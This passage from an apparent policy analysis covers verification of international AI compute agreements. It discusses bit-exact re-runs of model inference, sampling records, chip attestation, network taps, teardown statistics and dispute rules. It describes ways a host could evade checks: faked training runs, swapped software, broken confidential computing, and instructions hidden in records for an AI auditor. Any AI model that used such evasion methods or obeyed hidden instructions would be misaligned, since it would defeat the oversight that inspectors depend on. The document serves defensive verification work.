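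Counting one bit per fault may also favour the inspectorate by understating how much a fault can reveal. If a cluster can choose which one of 1,024 checks to spoil, its choice conveys ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The two sides could prevent this by releasing a single result for all 1,024 checks, either "all agreed" or "not all agreed". A single fault would then reveal only one bit, but it would delay 1,023 sound results.

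The cap should also apply to the host's cluster, because a host that expects a damaging verdict could otherwise block it by making its cluster disagree. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from faults and repeated checks is acceptable. A very low cap protects secrets only if honest clusters almost never disagree, which depends on how precisely they can repeat AI work.

### Repeating AI work exactly

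Running the same model twice on the same request often gives different answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to pick the most likely token every time.

Rounding explains most of this. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In AI software, the order depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests being processed together, which changes with demand.

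The order is usually predictable for someone who knows these details. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran several families of models on Nvidia chips and got identical results, down to the last bit, if he fixed five things:

- the model of chip
- the software versions
- the weights and their number format
- the way the chips divided up the work
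- the batch size

Cards of the same model from two cloud providers also gave identical results. Some AI models with weights stored as whole numbers were exceptions, because one software routine added numbers in whatever order they arrived. One of these AI models, Qwen3 8B, gave repeatable results with a different routine.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. He tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that alternates feed-forward and attention blocks. For the feed-forward block, the program exactly matched the output of four types of Nvidia chip (A100, L40, L40S and H100). For the more complicated attention block, it matched all 71 million numbers he compared, with an input of 4,000 tokens. An inspectorate might therefore be able to check the host's work without AI chips.

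Exact re-runs could also expose hidden work. If a host secretly adds its own request to a batch, the batch size changes, which may change the rounding in the customers' answers. But this clue is unreliable. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting how the chips processed inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, and some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results when the chips generated answers. DeepSeek's V4 model uses software that removes the effect of batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require hosts to use software that preserves the effect.

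His results are good evidence that exact re-runs can work for models answering questions. But they come from a single preprint by the designer of the system that needs exact re-runs, and he tested the emulator only on Nvidia chips and one small model. He did not test training, which uses more of the unpredictable additions. He notes that developers can avoid these additions, and that leading developers already prefer to because avoiding them makes training more stable.

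### Close matches

If the inspectorate can't reproduce the host's exact set-up, it can look for a close match. Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. When Karvonen and colleagues used the same seed for the original run and the re-run, over 98 per cent of the tokens matched. They then made changes that a dishonest provider might make and measured how many tokens they needed to detect each one. They used Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, on A100 and H200 chips, and allowed a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

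| Change | Tokens needed, two smaller models | Largest model, with mixed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored with 4 bits instead of 16 | 100 to 500 | Detected |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 | Detected |
| Model's temporary memory stored less precisely | 1,000 to 5,000 | Detected |
| Slightly more random choice of tokens | A few thousand at most | Missed by the standard test |

The team could detect the last change by giving more weight to rare, large differences or by using the same chips and software for both runs.

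Deciding what counts as an honest difference is harder. When the team ran the largest model with another common software package, the results differed about as much as when they reduced the precision of its temporary memory. They left that package out of their main comparison. A host accused of a violation could also blame its software for the difference. A false alarm rate of 1 per cent would also produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000 checks where the host had complied. An exact re-run avoids these problems by giving a pass or fail.

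Companies may want approximate re-runs for their own protection. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used them to look for stolen weights hidden in a chatbot's answers. In tests on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, the method limited a thief to less than 0.5 per cent of the answers' capacity to carry hidden data. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They assume that the thief has no other way to get the weights out and that the server doing the re-runs is trustworthy. Between rivals, the evaluation environment would have to ensure that the server is trustworthy.

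Both teams save time by giving the chip a complete answer and checking all its tokens at once, but a sabotaged chip that has the answer could fake agreement with it. The small computer could instead compare something the chip hasn't been given, such as numbers from inside the model. In a second method, Karvonen and colleagues compared such numbers in compressed form and detected the 4-bit weights within two tokens. On its own, though, that method shows only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it.

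### What a sample can and cannot show

The inspectorate only has to re-run a small sample. If the host falsified 0.1 per cent of its records, the chance of finding at least one false record among 3,200 chosen at random is

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

The total number of records barely affects this, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Cankaya estimates that three high-end server processors could do 3,200 re-runs in a day for answers of typical length from a large model. If the processors also had to imitate the rounding, the same work would take at least 30. His pessimistic case, with ten times as many records and much longer texts, would need at least 2,750 processors.

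A re-run can match perfectly even if the host is cheating. Baker and colleagues describe a host that submits "training" code that only overwrites the weights with values the host prepared earlier. Running that code again would give exactly the weights the host claimed. A host could also join records from different training runs and present them as one run. Only the joins would look wrong, so a random sample would probably miss them.

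One defence is to make the host use its training data in a random order it can't choose. Another is to check whether each saved copy of the model has memorised the data it was most recently trained on. Researchers have done only limited tests of these defences. Random ordering also doesn't suit training runs in which the model generates new data.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the evaluation environment unnecessary. They would let a host prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data, so no foreign program would have to read the records. Cankaya treats them as a fallback because they are still slow. He cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 3,200 proofs would take 30 chips a full day. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so they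 don't automatically reproduce an AI chip's rounding.

### Attestation and confidential computing

A host that doesn't want foreign computers in its building may prefer attestation by its own chips, which typically works as follows:

1. When a machine starts, a feature called secure boot checks the signature on each piece of software before running it.
2. The chip records a hash of the software.
3. The inspectorate sends a new random number, so that the host can't reuse an old reply.
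4. The chip signs the hash and the number with a secret key that it has held since manufacture.
5. The inspectorate checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one.

Confidential computing adds a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator can't read. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspectorate could run its tests there without fully disclosing them to the host, and release only a few bits. This would appeal to an inspectorate that doesn't want the host to learn what its tests miss. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that outside auditors could evaluate a model this way without access to its weights. They think some of these mechanisms may need only a software update on existing chips.

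With confidential computing, the host has to trust the chip's manufacturer as much as the inspectorate does, because a program the host can't observe will be reading the host's secrets. The manufacturer also has to protect the signing keys. Like any other hash, the signed statement identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is harmless.

A dishonest host could start the approved software for the check and replace it afterwards. It could also connect chips that report their work to others that don't. Baker and colleagues suggest surprise queries and chips that check one another, but warn that surprise queries may be incompatible with an air gap. They also note that when manufacturers tried to stop owners from switching off secure boot, the manufacturers' products had exploitable flaws.

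Security researchers have repeatedly broken confidential computing. In 2025, several academic teams did so by placing inexpensive circuits between a server's processor and its memory, and some recovered the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make a machine report that it is running approved software while it runs something else. Chip makers generally do not promise protection against people who can physically alter a machine, and the host can do that because it owns the machines and the building. Attestation can still make cheating harder, but it looks too weak for rivals to rely on alone.

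### Updates and prior approval

A new file format doesn't affect Cankaya's taps, because they run no changeable software and never interpret the contents of packets. But someone has to visit the site to correct a mistake, with both sides watching.

Some of the updates in the evaluation environment follow from the host's own upgrades. When Cankaya compared versions 11.8 and 12.1 of Nvidia's software, the numbers inside a Qwen model differed by 1 to 5 per cent, but versions 12.8 and 12.9 showed no difference on the A100. To repeat a three-year-old calculation exactly, the clusters would need the old software or an accurate imitation of it. They could then use the newest analysis program to look for violations in the same record. States would have to archive old re-run software along with the records.

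Analysis programs will probably change fastest, especially if they include AI models. Cankaya cites Agentic Witnessing, a method in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so 1,000 questions could reveal up to 2,000 bits. The host would learn little about such an auditor from its source code, because its behaviour depends mainly on its weights. The inspectorate's worry is that the host could hide instructions to the auditor in the records.

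The host would be better protected if states fixed the format of the results in advance and used a simple device to enforce it. A new analysis program could then check for different things but could not send out longer results. Reviewers would still have to consider what each "yes" or "no" might reveal.

If someone discovers that a program leaks secrets, the host will want to stop it that day. Stopping it does little harm if the taps keep working and the host keeps its records, because the inspectorate can do the missed checks later. Either side could therefore be allowed to stop a program, but both would have to sign the corrected version before it restarted. A reproducible build would speed up the review, since both sides could read just the changed lines and confirm that the new file came from the corrected source. They would also need a deadline for restarting, or the host could use a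 minor flaw to postpone checks indefinitely.

The faulty version would still have two valid signatures, so the device that loads programs needs a list of withdrawn versions. But the clusters may need that version to repeat old work, in which case engineers would have to correct the flaw without changing the order of any additions.

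## A worked procedure for admitting an AI inspection kit

In this hypothetical case, two rival states have agreed to run only approved models at their declared AI clusters. One state operates a cluster of 20,000 chips behind an air gap, with 20 data cables to the outside. An inspectorate acting for the other state wants to put two network taps on each cable and set up an evaluation environment in a guarded room nearby. The procedure below adapts the CWC's sequence for devices that contain complex chips, stay on site for years and read secret data. Nobody has tried it, and the numbers of units and days are illustrative.

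### Before delivery

The two states can start as the CWC does, with a written specification that limits what each device may do. The specification would let a tap hash the traffic on a cable, but not transmit by radio or store anything permanently. Baker and colleagues estimate that recording all the traffic a tap receives inside a cluster would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so a tap couldn't store much of it. But the ban on storage has to cover small amounts too, because a hidden memory chip could still keep a few valuable pages.

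The OPCW mostly specifies what equipment must do and lets the Secretariat choose the product. That won't work here, because the host will judge the installed taps by dismantling others from the same batch, so all of them have to be identical. The specification therefore needs an exact parts list, which technical staff on both sides can revise without waiting for a conference. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) of Los Alamos National Laboratory suggest a good test of the documentation, which is whether an independent party could build a copy from it. They also want to exclude "black boxes", meaning any element that one side doesn't fully understand, but that rule is hard to meet with a modern chip.

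The host's advance study needs a bigger change. OPCW members can study new instruments, but their right to open one is unclear. Here, three months before delivery, the host would receive five taps to keep and dismantle, much as New START let each side buy or examine a unit of every detector model. Its specialists would record how a genuine tap looks under X-rays, how much power it draws and what radio signals it gives off. The inspectorate would keep identical reference units. The host could learn about the design from these samples, but not about the taps that arrive later, because a dishonest inspectorate would send clean samples.

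Some of the laboratory methods already exist. MIRI points to SAE AS6171, a standard for detecting counterfeit electronic parts, and to the SL5 Standard for AI security, which calls for X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical testing. These methods suit a buyer who suspects a supplier of selling cheap copies, but an intelligence service has more money than a counterfeiter and can make an altered part look much more like the reference part.

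Certification would require two signatures instead of the Technical Secretariat's one. The inspectorate would certify that each tap hashes correctly, and the host would certify that the design stays within the agreed limits. Both would sign a list of serial numbers, parts and the hash of the circuit configuration in the taps' chips.

### Letting the host choose

The OPCW's entry check has to fit the inspection timetable and may not disable the equipment. Both rules should go. A permanent installation doesn't have to start within hours, and the host can't learn much about a chip without destroying it. The rest of the procedure can stay, including the inspectors' presence, the written reasons for any exclusion and the joint seal on excluded items. Delivery would then work like this:

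1. The inspectorate delivers 100 identical taps to a store on the site that neither side can open alone.
2. Both sides compare the serial numbers with the certificate, then weigh and X-ray every tap.
3. The host picks 22 taps by any method it likes and takes them to its own laboratory, where it may destroy them. They never come back.
4. The other 78 stay in the store under joint seal.
5. If the laboratory finds nothing, the host picks 40 of the 78 and decides which cable each will go on. The remaining 38 become spares.

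The host assigns the taps to cables, so the inspectorate can't steer a doctored one to the cable it would most like to read. The inspectorate loses nothing by this, since the host has never been alone with any of the 78. The inspectorate can also take a few spares home at any time to check whether anyone tampered with them in the store, and the host has no reason to object because those taps have never carried its data.

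Kowitt's team proposed the same kind of choice for warhead instruments, while in the Los Alamos procedure the inspectors choose. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* that random selection only moves the problem. The laboratory has more time and better tools than an airport official, but both sides now have to be sure that nobody has touched the other copies since the choice. A tap fits well with the paper's recommendation of modules small enough to duplicate cheaply and transport easily, but not so small that people lose track of them.

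The small control computers in the inspectorate's part of the evaluation environment would arrive as a separate batch and go through the same steps. The fast AI chips beside them cost too much to destroy in large numbers, but Cankaya's design doesn't require anyone to trust those chips.

### How many taps to take apart

The chance that the laboratory finds at least one altered tap is

P = 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

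Here *p* is the share of taps that someone has altered, *d* is the chance that a teardown of an altered tap finds the alteration, and *n* is the number of taps the laboratory examines. The results below assume that one tap in ten is altered.

| *d* | Chance of detection with 22 teardowns | Teardowns needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 22 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 45 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 230 |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

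The formula assumes a batch so large that removing a few taps doesn't change the share of altered ones. For a batch of 100 with ten altered taps and perfect teardowns, the exact chance of detection with 22 teardowns is about 93 per cent, so the formula slightly understates it. At *d* = 0.1, the batch is too small, because dismantling all 100 taps would give only a 65 per cent chance of detection and leave none to install.

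A more serious assumption is that each teardown is an independent attempt. Suppose *d* is 0.5 because the laboratory isn't sure that its microscope can reveal this kind of alteration. If the microscope can't, the laboratory will miss the alteration in every tap. The overall chance of detection is therefore half of 90 per cent, or 45 per cent, and further teardowns can't raise it above 50 per cent.

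Sampling is also weak against an inspectorate that alters just one tap. The host has a 22 per cent chance of picking that tap for its laboratory and a 40 per cent chance of installing it. *TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) says that destructive testing of chips likewise works only if the attacker has altered a large share of them. If 50 chips in a batch of 100,000 have been altered, a buyer would have to destroy about 8,000 for a 98 per cent chance of finding an altered one.

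The value of *d* depends on the alteration. A competent laboratory should nearly always find an extra radio or memory chip on a circuit board. Changes inside a chip are much harder to find. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied electron microscope images of four chips. A laboratory has to destroy a chip to get such images. Their method found every altered component in an earlier set of test cases. But all four chips used components that look the same in the images and do different things, and the team used such look-alikes to design a working backdoor for a processor. The value of *d* would be close to zero for that kind of alteration.

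The result applies to those images, and the team notes that more expensive imaging could tell some of the components apart. Chip designers can also avoid the look-alikes at little cost. The two states could specify this for a purpose-made chip, but not for an off-the-shelf one.

So the host should use teardowns to find crude additions, but assume that a teardown won't reveal a sabotaged chip. If an altered tap gets through, the optical splitter and the relay still protect the host.

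Twenty-two taps are affordable, but the inspectorate could not sample the host's own hardware as freely. MIRI estimates that taking apart ten AI racks would disassemble or destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a four-level scale for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues, which puts destructive testing of hardware samples at the top level. They judged the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", but the top level also includes continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception, which is much harder than taking hardware apart.

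### Installation and operation

The CWC has few rules on installation, because inspectors usually carry their instruments in and out. The closest model is the OPCW's arrangement at plants that destroy chemical weapons, where the host does the physical work while inspectors watch. The host's technicians would connect the taps, and both sides would photograph the cabling. For seals, MIRI suggests embedding electronics in clear resin with reflective particles, whose random pattern would be hard to copy. Both sides would then send a test file through each tap and compare its hash with the expected one.

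For the first month, the cluster would run only public models on made-up requests. None of the taps would have been exposed to secret data, so any of them could leave the building. At the end of the month, the inspectorate would pick four installed taps to take home, the host would pick another four to dismantle, and spares would replace all eight. This could reveal tampering during installation, but a patient host would wait until after the trial to tamper with the taps.

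The CWC lets a host restrict where and when inspectors use a device. The host has to give up that right once secret work begins, because a host that could switch off a tap for an hour could run a forbidden model during that hour. If both taps on a cable stop, the cable should therefore shut down automatically. The host would keep its right to see everything the taps send out.

Chips that check themselves could reveal some alterations that only become active months later. Wu and colleagues tested circuits that compare a chip's results with encoded predictions while it runs. On specialised chips, the circuits detected 99.998 per cent of the simulated alterations that an attacker could make without detailed knowledge of the design, and they could add as little as 7.4 per cent to the chip's area. The circuits would mainly help the inspectorate, because they catch wrong results but not leaks by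 radio or through changes in power use.

### When something goes wrong

The two states should settle the likely disputes before any equipment arrives. The third party that runs one of the evaluation clusters can act as arbitrator.

| Event | Who decides | What both sides record | What the inspection loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host rejects a tap | The host, up to an agreed number | Serial number, and a reason once the host has used up that number | One spare |
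| A hash fails to match | A joint technical team, then the arbitrator after 30 days | Both hashes, the time and the test results, all kept on site | At worst, proof of what passed through the cable at that moment |
| A tap breaks | Either side can report it, and both attend the replacement | The fault, both serial numbers and the seals | The second reading on one cable until the replacement |
| An urgent patch arrives | Either side can stop the program, but both must approve the new version | The flaw, the changed lines and both signatures | Time, but no evidence |
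| A tap that has seen secrets must leave | The host can refuse, and both sides then destroy the tap on site | Serial number, parts found and photographs of the remains | The chance to examine the tap in its own laboratory |

The host should be able to reject ten taps without giving a reason, since explaining a rejection might reveal how sensitive its instruments are. A dishonest host gains little from this, because every replacement comes from the same sealed store. To reject the whole batch, the host would need evidence. If it finds a hidden radio in a tap it dismantled alone, the inspectorate can claim that the host planted it. The two sides should then open more taps from the store together. If one in ten is altered and the radio is easy to see, opening another 22 would reveal a second example about 90% of the time. If the inspectorate altered only one tap, the host may never be able to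 prove it.

Each cable has a second tap mainly in case of a mismatched hash. If one tap's hash matches the host's and the other's doesn't, the tap that doesn't match is probably faulty or altered. The matching hash leaves the site as usual, a spare replaces the suspect tap, and the inspection loses nothing. The disputed hash stays on site because it could contain stolen data.

If both taps agree but the host's copy of the traffic differs, the host's copy is suspect, because two independent faults will almost never produce the same wrong hash. Two altered taps could, but if one tap in ten is altered and the host pairs them at random, only about one pair in 110 would consist of two altered taps. Random pairing offers no protection if the inspectorate has altered the whole batch. Cankaya would use devices from different supply chains to make a shared fault less likely, although the host would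 then have two batches to sample.

The host's copy may also be wrong for an innocent reason, such as a failing disk, so the host should keep two copies. If the team can't find a cause within 30 days, the arbitrator decides which side's fault limit the mismatch counts against. The limit for single-tap faults must not be too strict, because at one fault in a trillion hashes, the rate assumed earlier for a larger cluster, this cluster would have about eight a year. Mismatches in which both taps contradict the host should be far rarer, so even a few would justify a special inspection.

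When a tap breaks, nobody should repair it on site, because a repair would give someone a reason to open it. The host picks a spare and its technicians install it while inspectors watch. The broken tap goes into the store under joint seal. If each tap lasts five years on average, 40 taps will need about eight replacements a year, and the 30 spares left after the trial will last nearly four years. The inspectorate then has to deliver a new batch, and the host takes another sample apart.

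The host's own hardware will fail much more often. Cankaya and colleagues use data from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, this cluster would have almost ten failures a day, too many for a joint team to attend every repair. The host should do these repairs itself while guards log every part that goes in. The old parts should stay on site, where inspectors can examine a random sample. Occasionally opening a repaired server could also reveal an undeclared hard drive, which the host might use to evade a memory wipe.

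An urgent patch affects only the evaluation environment. Once either side has stopped a program, the reviewers have 14 days to approve a corrected version. If they miss the deadline, the clusters go back to the last approved version without the flaw. If there isn't one, the checks are postponed and the host has to keep its records for longer. The reviewers should not approve a patch just because time is running out, since an inspectorate that wanted to hide a leak in a patch would probably call it urgent.

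**Removal.** MacArthur, Hauck and Thron would require that no sensitive information remain in an instrument once it is switched off. A tap that met this rule could safely leave the site, but the host would have to prove that it contains no hidden memory, which is as hard as proving that it has no hidden function. Wiping the memory may not be enough, because a wipe may not reach leftover capacity in flash memory, which Cankaya lists as an unsolved problem. The safest rule is that no tap or computer leaves after handling secrets. Optical splitters are an exception because they can't store data.

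Before a tap is permanently switched off, the inspectorate should be able to test it on site. It could repeat a secret series of test inputs that it ran before installation, as Vavrek's team proposed for radiation detectors, and compare the hashes. This might reveal that the host had changed the tap, but a laboratory examination would be much more likely to. If either side already suspects tampering or misuse, the tap stays under joint seal for up to 60 days while the arbitrator investigates, since destroying it sooner could eliminate the evidence.

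The two sides then dismantle the tap together and check every chip against the parts list before they shred it. Weighing the debris instead would be unreliable, because a missing memory chip can weigh less than a gram. The agreement also has to set a maximum fragment size, small enough that nobody can recover data from a piece of a chip. The same rules apply to every disk and control computer in the evaluation environment, and the remains stay with the host.
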